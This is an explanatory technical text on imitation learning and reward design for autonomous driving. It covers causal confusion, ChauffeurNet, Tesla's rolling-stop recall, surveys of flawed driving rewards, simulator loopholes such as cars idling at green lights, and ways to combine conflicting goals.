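| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

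The version with more information predicted the recordings better but drove much worse. The collision counts had a spread of 5.7 around the 6.5, so they are weak evidence on their own. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong. When they displayed the player's previous move on the screen, the policy predicted unseen recordings more accurately but scored lower in the game.

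Their remedy is to train one network with different inputs hidden at random, then find out which inputs it should use by letting it drive or by asking an expert. Because n inputs give 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten inputs, they fit a simple model to the results instead of trying every one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* objects that they used simplified tasks to which they had added the misleading input themselves. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both the expert and the list of possible causes by varying the state in which a task starts. They showed this on two standard control exercises, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simulated arm, which are much simpler than driving through a busy junction.

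### How ChauffeurNet went beyond copying

Bansal and colleagues at Waymo dealt with both compounding errors and causal confusion in a system that could drive a real car. Their network, ChauffeurNet, took as input a top-down drawing of an 80 m by 80 m area instead of camera images. The drawing showed the lanes, traffic lights and intended route, with other road users as boxes. The network's output was the car's path for the next two seconds. They trained it on about 26 million examples, or roughly 60 days of continuous driving, and found that imitation alone was not enough. On a narrow street with a parked car, for instance, the network would get stuck or hit the parked car.

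Stop signs were one of the researchers' examples of causal confusion. A network that sees the car's past motion can learn to stop at a sign only when the car is already slowing down, and would then never stop when the network is driving. The researchers therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples, so that the network had to find another reason for the stop, such as the sign.

To reduce compounding errors, ChauffeurNet added artificial mistakes to the training data. It shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original. The network could then practise returning to the lane without anyone having to leave it on a real road. Each artificial example counted for a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would learn to recover without also learning to swerve.

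They also added losses that had nothing to do with resemblance. One measured how much the car's predicted position overlapped with other road users:

collision loss = (1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The sum runs over all the squares of a grid W wide and H high. B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a square, and Obj is 1 if another road user occupies the square and 0 otherwise. A similar loss penalised leaving the road. The recordings contained no crashes, so a network that had learned to copy them would soon have a collision loss near zero and learn nothing more from it. Some of the invented paths ran into other cars or off the road, so the network could keep learning from these losses.

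The team then tested five versions in simulation. Each test had 20 variants:

| Version | Parked car ahead | Starting off-centre before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with past motion hidden half the time | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| Plus invented mistakes | Hit it about half the time | Recovered in half |
| Plus collision, off-road and similar losses | Hit it about half the time | Recovered in half |
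| Same, with half the weight on imitation | Hit it about half the time | Always recovered |
| Same, with imitation switched off for a random half of the examples | Hit it in 10% | Always recovered |

Adding the new losses at full strength made no visible difference in these two tests. Results improved when the team also put less emphasis on imitation, which suggests that the two goals conflicted. The version with half the weight on imitation did better behind a slow car than the final version, which twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to squeeze past. With so few variants, a 10% collision rate means two collisions, and both may have been unavoidable because some variants began at very high speed.

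Bansal and colleagues conceded that the network did not yet fully match conventional planning software. They expected further progress to come from exploring rare situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, and Waymo has since taken that approach. The model in Waymo's 2025 scaling study takes in lists of road lines, traffic-light states and past positions instead of drawings, and predicts the movements of eight road users at once over the next 11 seconds. Practice in simulated traffic now provides much of the training that the invented mistakes once did, and penalties for collisions have mostly become terms in a reward.

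### What more data buys

Baniodeh and colleagues measured what happens when the design stays fixed and only the scale changes. They trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, using seven different amounts of computation. The prediction loss fell along a smooth curve:

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + L∞

C is the amount of computation, a and b are constants fitted to the results, with b below zero, and L∞ is a floor. The estimates imply that the best way to use ten times as much computation is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were around 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation, which helps because they have to run inside a car.

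The obstacle with two ways round it shows why the loss may have a floor. Even a policy that knows everything about the scene cannot know which side the next driver will choose, so its loss cannot fall below 0.69. The researchers are not sure that their own floor has this cause. It could also come from limited data, overlap between examples, or details missing from the model's inputs.

The researchers then gave each model a route and let it drive in 30-second simulations, where some of the other traffic could react. The number of failed scenarios also fell steadily as scale increased. They conclude that lower prediction error can be a good proxy for better driving.

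That conclusion depends on what counted as a failure. A scenario failed if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human had. A car that safely drove on where a hesitant human had stopped would therefore fail. Because the failure count, like the imitation loss, partly measures resemblance to the human driver, one would expect the two to move together to some extent. The count also doesn't show how much of the improvement was in collisions. The researchers also adjusted the progress bonus so that all the models were about equally assertive, which makes the comparison fairer but removes one way the models might have differed on the road.

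In earlier studies, the model with the lower error was sometimes the worse driver. ChauffeurNet's imitation-only version had a lower error on 10,000 recorded examples than the final version, but drove much worse. In the video game experiment, the policy that predicted better had more collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that their results differ because such studies compared models with different designs and objectives, whereas theirs changed only the scale. That seems a good explanation. A lower loss probably does mean better driving when one model is just a bigger version of the other, but it can be misleading when one has an extra input or a different objective. Engineers then have to test how both models drive.

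Adding more data of the same kind also has limits. Extra laps did not help the kart, while Waymo's millions of trips were varied enough that they probably included some recoveries. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited the scarcity of recoveries in training data as a reason to refine policies after imitation, so larger data sets have evidently not removed the problem.

### Tesla and the stop sign

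Tesla's handling of stop signs began with a rule that people wrote. The company set it out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that carmakers file with the US road-safety regulator. In October 2020, an update to the test version of Full Self-Driving introduced a function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. Seven conditions had to hold:

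- the driver had switched the function on in the settings
- the junction was an all-way stop
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- it could see well enough on the approach
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any of them failed, the car came to a complete stop. Many human drivers follow roughly the same rule, but rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most US states, as Motor Authority noted. Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles and used a software update to switch the function off. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. A second recall followed in February 2023, over manoeuvres that the regulator said "could potentially infringe upon local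 traffic laws or customs", according to Fortune (2023).

The account of what came next relies on press reports and Isaacson's book. By early 2023, Isaacson writes, Tesla's new learned planner had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. That August, Musk showed version 12 of the software in a live drive. InsideEVs reported that the car slowed at one stop sign instead of halting, and drove over the painted marking. Musk said version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had almost none. Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI work, said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. The figure came from Tesla's own data, and nobody outside the company has checked how it defined a stop. Teslarati, also drawing on Isaacson, reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to creep through stop signs as people do.

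One stop sign in one demonstration is weak evidence of what the software usually did. But if Elluswamy's figure is even roughly right, imitation would produce a rolling stop. Suppose Tesla had a million recordings of cars at stop signs. About 5,000 would show a full stop, and 995,000 would show a roll with a lowest speed of, say, 2 m/s. A policy trained on these recordings with squared error would slow to 1.99 m/s. If engineers counted each full stop 199 times, so that stops and rolls had equal weight, the policy would slow to 1 m/s, which is still illegal. With the same weighting, a policy that predicts several trajectories would give a full stop a probability of one half.

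The graders could instead discard every recording of a rolling stop. It is unclear whether they would do so under Musk's standard, because a five-star Uber driver may well roll through an empty junction without losing a star. Even the 5,000 full stops could train the policy to stop for people and cars but ignore the sign, since many of those drivers presumably stopped because somebody was crossing. Engineers would need recordings of drivers who stopped at empty junctions, and by Tesla's count such recordings are very rare. Without them, engineers would have to set this goal another way, with a penalty for rolling or a written rule that makes the car stop.

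## Writing a reward function

An engineer can use a reward function to train a car to make the full stop that human drivers rarely make at empty junctions. The engineer subtracts points whenever the simulated car passes a stop sign without halting, and training makes that behaviour less likely. The hard part is choosing the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the reward for saving time by rolling through outweighs it. If it is too large, a car that still stops unreliably may learn to avoid the junction altogether.

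### Return and discounting

The return is the total reward for a drive, usually with the discount factor γ applied at every step. A common choice is γ = 0.99 with ten steps a second. A crash 30 seconds away is then 300 steps away and counts for about 5% of a crash now, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Suppose a manoeuvre earns 6 extra points at once but leads to a crash 30 seconds later, with a penalty of 100. It scores 6 − 100 = −94 without discounting but 6 − 4.9 = 1.1 with it, so training with discounting favours the manoeuvre.

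Few manoeuvres make a crash certain that far ahead, so the discount probably matters more for ordinary mistakes whose effects appear later. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s in the wrong lane misses its exit a kilometre later, after 400 steps, and the discounted loss is less than 2% of its full value.

Engineers usually choose the discount factor γ to make learning easier, not to express how much they care about the future. A policy learns more easily from rewards that quickly follow an action than from rewards that arrive hundreds of actions later. Knox, Allievi and colleagues note in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023) that the undiscounted sum is generally considered the correct goal for a task with a definite end, such as a drive to a destination. Nearly all the driving papers they examined used a discount anyway.

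The effect of γ also depends on how long a step lasts. From the settings that the team collected, one can work out how much an event 30 seconds away counted in different projects:

| Discount factor | Length of a step | Weight of an event 30 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.033 s | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 s | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.4 s | 47% |
| 0.99 | 2 s | 86% |
| 1 | 0.1 s | 100% |

Someone who copies 0.99 from one project to another can therefore change the goal without changing the reward. With steps of 0.1 seconds, increasing γ to 0.999 would raise the weight to 74%, but would usually make learning slower and less stable.

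### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for faults in a reward function. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for information that the papers left out.

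| Check | What counts as a failure | How many failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives instead of what it achieves, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19, with 2 more arguable |
| Order of preference | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked even at a crash rate no one would accept | 9 of 9 |
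| Loopholes | The trained car has a bad habit that the reward encourages | 1 mild case, no disastrous ones |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Engineers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | 8 of the 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount, step length or conditions that end a drive | 9 of 10 |

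Failing any of the first five checks means the reward itself is faulty, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign. The 2021 version of the article treated missing outcomes as only a warning.

Whether a reward function is missing an outcome depends on the list one starts from. Knox and colleagues checked reward functions for progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car, and they admit that the exercise is subjective. Research on simulated cars understandably ignored fuel, but a reward with no term for comfort does not penalize harsh braking.

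A reward function can also include an outcome but measure it badly. Suppose the reward for progress is the share of the route that the car completes. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip. A taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off gets the same average, although most passengers would much prefer it.

### What a crash has to cost

The second and third checks compare driving with staying parked. Suppose a car earns 0.1 points per metre, or 100 per kilometre, and loses 100 points per crash. Driving then scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once per kilometre. On a 10 km trip, a car that is certain to crash halfway still scores 500 − 100 = 400, while a parked car scores 0.

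Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test in this way had the same fault. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use. Knox and colleagues calculated that a car that crashed halfway along a 1 km route earned 501 points, because it gained a point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for total damage to the car.

The other two rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, so the team asked how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and parking score the same:

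p × (score for success) + (1 − p) × (score for a crash) = (score for staying parked)

One of the two reward functions was for turning at a junction. Success scored 0.8, a crash −10.1 and staying parked −1, so attempting the turn and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of success is p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835. That is about five successful turns for every crash, or one crash per 110 metres of driving. The strictest of the nine reward functions had its break-even point at one crash per 1.02 km. According to the team, a policy at that point would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

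By federal estimates, Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023 and had about 6.1 million crashes that the police recorded. That is roughly one crash per 850,000 km. The distance per crash is shorter for an individual driver, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle and many minor ones never reach the police. In the simple reward above, the crash penalty would have to be 85 million points instead of 100 to cancel the points earned over 850,000 km.

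A car trained with a low crash penalty will not necessarily crash every kilometre, because a policy still scores higher by avoiding any crash it can avoid without losing progress. The size of the penalty matters when safety reduces progress, as when a car waits for a larger gap in traffic. In a drive of fixed duration, a car that cruises at 10 m/s loses 50 metres, or 5 points, by waiting five seconds. With a penalty of 100 points, waiting raises the expected score only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 5 percentage points.

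The researchers kept penalties low because a policy crashes constantly at the start of training, and if it loses millions of points for each crash, it soon learns to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a small one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. They also suggest pricing every outcome in money, so that the penalty has some basis outside the training run. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Their comparison with human drivers is a harsh standard for projects that never left a simulator, and they exempt one of the nine, a racing game. Reusing such a reward for a real car, however, would be a serious matter.

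### Dense rewards, sparse rewards and loopholes

The simplest reward for a drive is 1 point for arriving and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, meaning the policy hardly ever receives it. If an untrained policy has a 50% chance of getting through each of 20 junctions, it arrives about once in a million drives, and the other drives give it nothing to learn from.

A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every step. Engineers often make a reward denser by reward shaping, which means adding points for behaviour they expect to lead to a good result. The reward functions in the papers Knox and colleagues examined gave points for overtaking and for keeping away from other vehicles, and took points off for changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead. These rewards and penalties are mostly sensible, but each is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes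 discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

Large enough points for shaping can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The team think this term is unfair, because the policy has correctly maximised the formula that people gave it. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

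A form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 prevents this. The engineer gives every situation s a value Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be minus the distance to the destination in metres, and let γ be 1. Moving 10 metres closer earns 10 points and moving 10 metres back loses them, so a full circle earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues proved that adding the shaping reward F never changes which policies are best. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, but none discussed a guarantee of this kind.

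Smaller loopholes are harder to notice. The team suggest taking a drive with an odd habit, changing only the habit, and comparing the two returns. If the odd version scores higher, the reward is encouraging the habit. In the mild loophole from their survey, the car in the racing game kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line, because the reward fell with distance from the middle.

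### Cars that waited at green lights

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in the reward of Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning system for CARLA. At every step, the Roach reward gives points for how closely the car's speed, position and heading match targets set by hand-written rules. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there earns full points for speed. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so during training the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red.

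Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the car is scored ten times a second, earning 1 point each time its speed is perfect. A car that stands still for the whole cycle earns 300 of the possible 350 points, with no risk of hitting anything. A beginner that drives on but earns only three-quarters of the speed points gets about 260, minus any penalty for crashes.

In many training runs the car eventually dropped the habit, but it still drove slowly towards green lights under the final policy. In one example it slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after it. The researchers presume, based on how the car drove, that slowing down raised its chance of catching the next red light.

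Their own system, CaRL, has a reward based on progress along the route:

rₜ = RCₜ × Πpₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. Πpₜ is the product of several soft penalties, each between 0 and 1. T is a terminal penalty for offences that end the drive. It is 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 for leaving the road, taking a wrong turn, standing still for more than 90 seconds or passing a stop sign without stopping.

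On a 1 km route at 10 m/s, the car completes 0.1% of the route per step and earns 0.1 points. The factor for speeding falls steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, so at 4 km/h over the limit the car earns 0.05. If it is also about to hit something at its current speed, a further factor of 0.5 reduces this to 0.025. The car can earn at most 100 points on a route, and it earns none while it waits at a green light.

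The team trained policies with both rewards and two batch sizes. The batch size is the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over in each update. The results are driving scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of the route completed with a deduction for every infraction. Each is the average of five training runs, with the spread between runs:

| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
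|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the small batch, the Roach reward worked better, probably because its constant feedback makes learning easier. With the large batch, the policy trained on the Roach reward did not drive at all on many routes. A car stopped in the middle of its lane and facing the right way already has full points for position and heading. If it sets off before it can steer, it loses those points before it gains much for speed, so every small change to the policy lowers the reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small batches give noisy updates, which can push a policy out of this trap by chance, while large batches smooth the noise away. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits their observation that the large-batch policy had begun to accelerate by the end of training but could not yet steer.

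The two rewards give similar scores when each is used at its better batch size, 34 for Roach and 38 for CaRL. But CaRL's simpler reward keeps working as batches grow, so many simulators can collect data in parallel. With 300 million steps of training and a batch size of 16,384, CaRL scored 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, though part of that gap is because CaRL had 30 times as much training data and a wider view of the road. A planner with hand-written rules, which was given the type of each test situation in advance, scored 73.

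CaRL's reward also fails some of the checks. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and one that never sets off scores 0. The researchers keep the crash penalty T small so that a beginner does not lose points just by starting to drive. The reward also falls with distance from the middle of the lane, which Knox and colleagues would count as shaping. Without that penalty, the car ignored the lanes.

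The formula has no separate reward for arriving sooner, because Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount for urgency. They use γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second. At 0.1 points per step, a long clear road ahead is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points. If the car first waits five seconds for a safer gap in traffic, the value drops to 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6. If it goes at once, with a probability p of crashing immediately and losing 1 point, the expected value is 10(1 − p) − p = 10 − 11p. Going at once scores higher whenever p is below about 0.36. Without a discount, waiting would not reduce the value, so the car should always wait. The calculation is crude and leaves out the soft penalty for near misses, but it suggests that γ can affect how much risk the car accepts more than the 1-point crash penalty does.

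In a second simulator, nuPlan, the reward had another gap. Scenes last 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose. The policies drove aggressively, so the team added a bonus for every step without a serious infraction, worth 60 of the 100 points. They also tried a version that added separate points for comfort, speed and distance from danger, in the proportions that nuPlan uses to score driving. Together with twice as much training, this raised the nuPlan score by about 2.5 points. In CARLA the same reward made driving worse, because a car could collect most of those points by standing still, whereas in nuPlan the car is already moving when the scene begins.

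All of these results come from simulations in which the cars had perfect information about their surroundings and were tested in the same towns where they trained. The comfort term in CARLA also allows braking of up to 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting ride might not be comfortable in a real car.

### Penalties without progress

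If a reward consists only of penalties, a car can get the highest possible return, 0, by staying parked. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DriveMind* when they compared their reward with 14 others in CARLA. They counted a drive as a success if the car reached its destination without a collision.

| Reward | Average speed | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions only (two learning algorithms) | 0.37 and 0.43 km/h | 0% |
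| LORD, a penalty for resembling a bad situation described in words | 0.17 km/h | 0% |
| LORD-Speed, which adds a reward for speed | 18.9 km/h | 67% |
| Chen-SAC, which adds up terms for speed, collisions, lane keeping and smooth steering | 21.4 km/h | 8% |

The most useful comparison is between LORD and LORD-Speed, because the two are so similar. Chen-SAC drove the fastest and seldom arrived without a collision.

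Wasif and colleagues ran each method only three times, using their own network and settings, and a method may do better with the settings its inventors chose. The car trained with the ASAP-RL reward, which does include progress, still averaged only 1.25 km/h and never succeeded, so a missing progress term cannot explain every car that stood still.

Penalties can be enough if the goal of making progress comes from somewhere else. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier project that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. The car drove anyway, partly because it also learned from recordings of human drivers, and partly because the simulator replayed recorded traffic, which ran into any car that stood in its way.

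### Tuning a reward by trial and error

All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues worked in much the same way. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This process catches the worst loopholes, which may be why the survey found none. But it also fits the reward to the algorithm, settings and length of training that the engineers happened to use.

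The CaRL experiment shows the danger. An engineer who compared the two rewards at a batch size of 256 would have picked Roach's, which scored 34 points to the other's 21. If the engineer had then used larger batches for the main training run, Roach's reward would have scored 2.

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their experiments in a small simulated world confirmed that people can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. They then watched experts design rewards and found that they overfit too. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in a given situation, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over time, and some of their rewards described the wrong task. Streets are far more complex than the simulated world, but the same mistake is easy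 to make in driving. Giving a car full points for standing at a red light looks right for any single step, and the problem appears only when one adds up the points over several changes of the light.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Engineers may use it to tune shaping rewards that they keep separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if watching the car has changed what they want from it.

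### An order of work

An engineer could combine these lessons in the following order:

1. List the outcomes that matter and the people they matter to. Measure each outcome without prescribing how to achieve it. For a stop sign, measure whether the car stood still before the line, and leave the braking to the policy.
2. Choose the length of a step, the discount and the events that end a drive. Work out how much a crash 10 and 30 seconds away will count, and write all of this down next to the reward.
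3. Before any training, describe a few drives on paper. Include a car that stays parked, one that arrives safely, one that crashes halfway, one that waits for ever at a green light and one that goes round in circles. Rank them by common sense, then calculate their returns. If the two orders differ, change the reward.
4. Calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same, and compare it with a rate that people would accept. Then calculate how much extra risk of a crash the reward would accept to save five seconds.
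5. Train a first policy. If it stands still or learns too slowly, start from a policy that has already learned by imitation, or add shaping as a separate term. Use the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe, or reduce the shaping to zero before training ends.
6. Watch the policy drive and look for odd habits. For each one, compare the return with that of the same drive without the habit.
7. Repeat the training with another batch size, a longer run and, if possible, a different algorithm. Compare the results on a measure that nobody used while tuning the reward, such as collisions per kilometre in towns that the policy has never seen.

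## Settling conflicts between goals

Even if a reward function measures every outcome well, its designer still has to decide how to combine the measurements, because the goals can conflict. Behind the double-parked van, the car would make more progress by passing, but waiting would be more cautious and more consistent with traffic law. Engineers can weight the goals and add them up, rank them, maximise one within limits set on the others, or multiply a weighted score by pass-or-fail checks.

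Adding simple numbers to the van scene shows how these methods differ. Waiting scores 0 on every goal. Passing brings 1 unit of progress, one breach of the solid line and a crash probability of 0.0001.

### Adding the goals up

A weighted sum is the most common method:

score = w₁ × progress − w₂ × crash probability − w₃ × line breaches

With weights of 1, 1,000 and 0.5, passing scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. That is more than 0, so the car passes. If the line weight rises to 1, passing scores −0.1 and the car waits. The decision changes at a line weight of 0.9, so raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would not change what the car does.

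The weights set how much progress on one goal offsets a failure on another. Here, one crash cancels the progress from passing 1,000 vans, and crossing a line cancels half the progress from passing one. A weighted sum can express any fixed-rate trade-off between goals, and it produces a single number for training to maximise.

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) changed the reward weights to suit the passenger. Their policy controls only the speed of a simulated car on a city road with one lane in each direction. At the speed limit, the car earns 3 points per second for speed under the "fast" command and 1.5 under the "comfort" command. The comfort formula also halves the reward for keeping a typical human distance to the car in front, and subtracts the square of the jerk. They trained a separate policy for each style,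 though reward conditioning can teach one policy many weightings.

In 25 test drives per style, the comfort policy stayed an average of 6.4 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 3.0 seconds for the fast policy. It was only slightly slower, averaging 4.4 m/s instead of 4.5. Neither policy had a collision.

Some of the relative weights look odd. The penalty for stopping for no reason is 10 points, the same as for running a red light. The penalty for a collision is 50 points, which the fast car regains from its speed reward in about 17 seconds of driving at the speed limit. These weights may have done no harm because a car that can only speed up or slow down in a single lane seldom gains much by taking a risk.

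Adjusting the weights also cannot correct a bad measurement. Braoui and colleagues first penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light, and it stopped too early. When they shortened the distance, it learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. They solved this by placing an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, so the car could treat a red light like any stopped vehicle ahead.

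A weighted sum has two other limits. It cannot forbid an action outright, because enough progress outweighs any finite penalty. It can also rule out a compromise that people would like. Suppose passing briskly scores 1 for progress and 0 for comfort, waiting scores 0 and 1, and edging past slowly scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, edging past always scores 0.4. One of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the car edge past. An engineer who wants this behaviour has to change the formula, for example by judging each option by the lower of its two scores.

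### Ranking the goals

In a strict ranking, the car compares its options on the most important goal and considers the next goal only if those options tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

If avoiding crashes ranks above every other goal, the car waits until the van moves, however long that takes, because waiting has a crash risk of 0 and passing has a risk of 0.0001. It would also wait if the risk of passing were one in a billion. Because almost any two actions differ slightly in risk, the lower-ranked goals hardly ever affect the choice.

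One remedy is to ignore risk below a threshold, for example by ranking options on max(0, p − 0.0005), where p is the crash probability. Waiting and passing then tie at 0, so the next goal decides. The car passes if making progress ranks above not crossing the line, and otherwise waits. But someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice also trades safety against progress.

A car that compares options by risk first and then by progress may have no best choice if it treats any two risks within 0.0005 of each other as equal. Suppose options A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.0004 and 0.0008, and progress of 0, 0.5 and 1. B beats A because their risks count as equal and B makes more progress. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's risk is lower by more than 0.0005, so each option loses to another.

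*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible kind of ranking, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule r assigns every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is 0 if the outcome obeys the rule and gets larger as the violation gets worse. For a speed limit, the number could be how long the car spends above it. Some rules rank above others, but two rules can have equal rank or no ranking between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x does.

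In one of their examples, which resembles the van scene, a car can stop behind a stationary vehicle, pass it closely within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. The top rule is not to remain blocked, so both ways of passing rank above stopping. The car stays in its lane if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the boundary if clearance ranks higher. nuTonomy's planning software produced both manoeuvres when the researchers swapped the order of the two rules. If they leave the two rules unranked, stopping is still ruled out, but the rulebook doesn't determine which way the car passes.

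This rulebook would also send the car past the double-parked van, as long as any higher-ranked collision rule scores a clear path as 0. If that rule counts every small probability of a crash, the car would again wait endlessly.

The researchers proved that three kinds of change preserve every existing strict preference. An engineer can rank two rules that had no ranking, merge rules of equal rank into one (for example as a weighted sum), or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore set the most important rules and let manufacturers add the rest. Adding a rule in the middle is not guaranteed to preserve existing preferences. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups.

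Strict priority can have uncomfortable results. In one test, researchers fed a planner false detections of two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car was doing 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. Under that ranking, no reduction in impact speed could justify a collision for which the car was to blame.

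A ranking works well for a planner that compares finished trajectories, which is how nuTonomy used it. Training a policy with a ranking is harder because most training methods need a number rather than an order. Engineers can approximate a ranking with weights that are far apart, such as 1,000,000, 1,000 and 1, but very large penalties early in training can teach a car to stand still.

### Setting limits on some goals

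An engineer can also maximise one goal while keeping others within limits. In reinforcement learning this is a constrained problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁ and C₂(π) ≤ d₂

Here J is the average progress of policy π. C₁ is its average crash probability, C₂ is its average number of line breaches, and d₁ and d₂ are the limits. The British requirement for an acceptably low risk of an infraction has this form.

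The usual method uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that the training adjusts by itself. The policy maximises

J(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂(C₂(π) − d₂)

and after each round every multiplier changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a small step size. If the policy exceeds a limit, the multiplier rises and breaking the limit costs more. If the policy is within the limit, the multiplier falls, though never below zero.

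Suppose the limits for the van scene are a crash probability of 0.0005 and an average of 0.2 line breaches. Even a car that always passes is well within the crash limit, so λ₁ falls to 0. Let λ₂ start at 0.5 and η be 0.1. Passing scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the car passes every time. It then averages one breach per scene, which is 0.8 above the limit, so λ₂ rises by 0.08 a round. After seven rounds λ₂ is 1.06, passing scores −0.06 and the car waits. It now averages no breaches, which is 0.2 below the limit, so λ₂ falls by 0.02 a round. Four rounds later λ₂ reaches 0.98, and the car passes again.

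From then on, the car repeatedly passes in one round and waits in the next four, provided it waits when the scores tie. Over many rounds it averages 0.2 breaches, but no single version of the policy has that average, so how the finished car behaves depends on when training stops. A real policy changes more gradually and may settle on passing with a probability of 0.2. Such a policy obeys the limit, but chance decides which vans the car passes.

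A limit on the whole drive makes more sense. If the car may cross a solid line once per 100 km, training favours crossing it where that gains the most progress, such as when stuck behind a parked van. The engineer can state the limit in units a regulator or passenger would understand, instead of guessing a weight.

The limits apply to averages, however, so a policy can satisfy them and still do something unacceptable on one drive. It also earns no extra reward for being safer than a limit requires. Suppose the car could enter a smaller gap in the oncoming traffic, for progress of 1.1 and a crash probability of 0.0004. Both ways of passing are within the crash limit, so training favors the smaller gap, which gives 10% more progress at four times the risk. To avoid this, an engineer can keep a fixed penalty for crashes as well as the limit.

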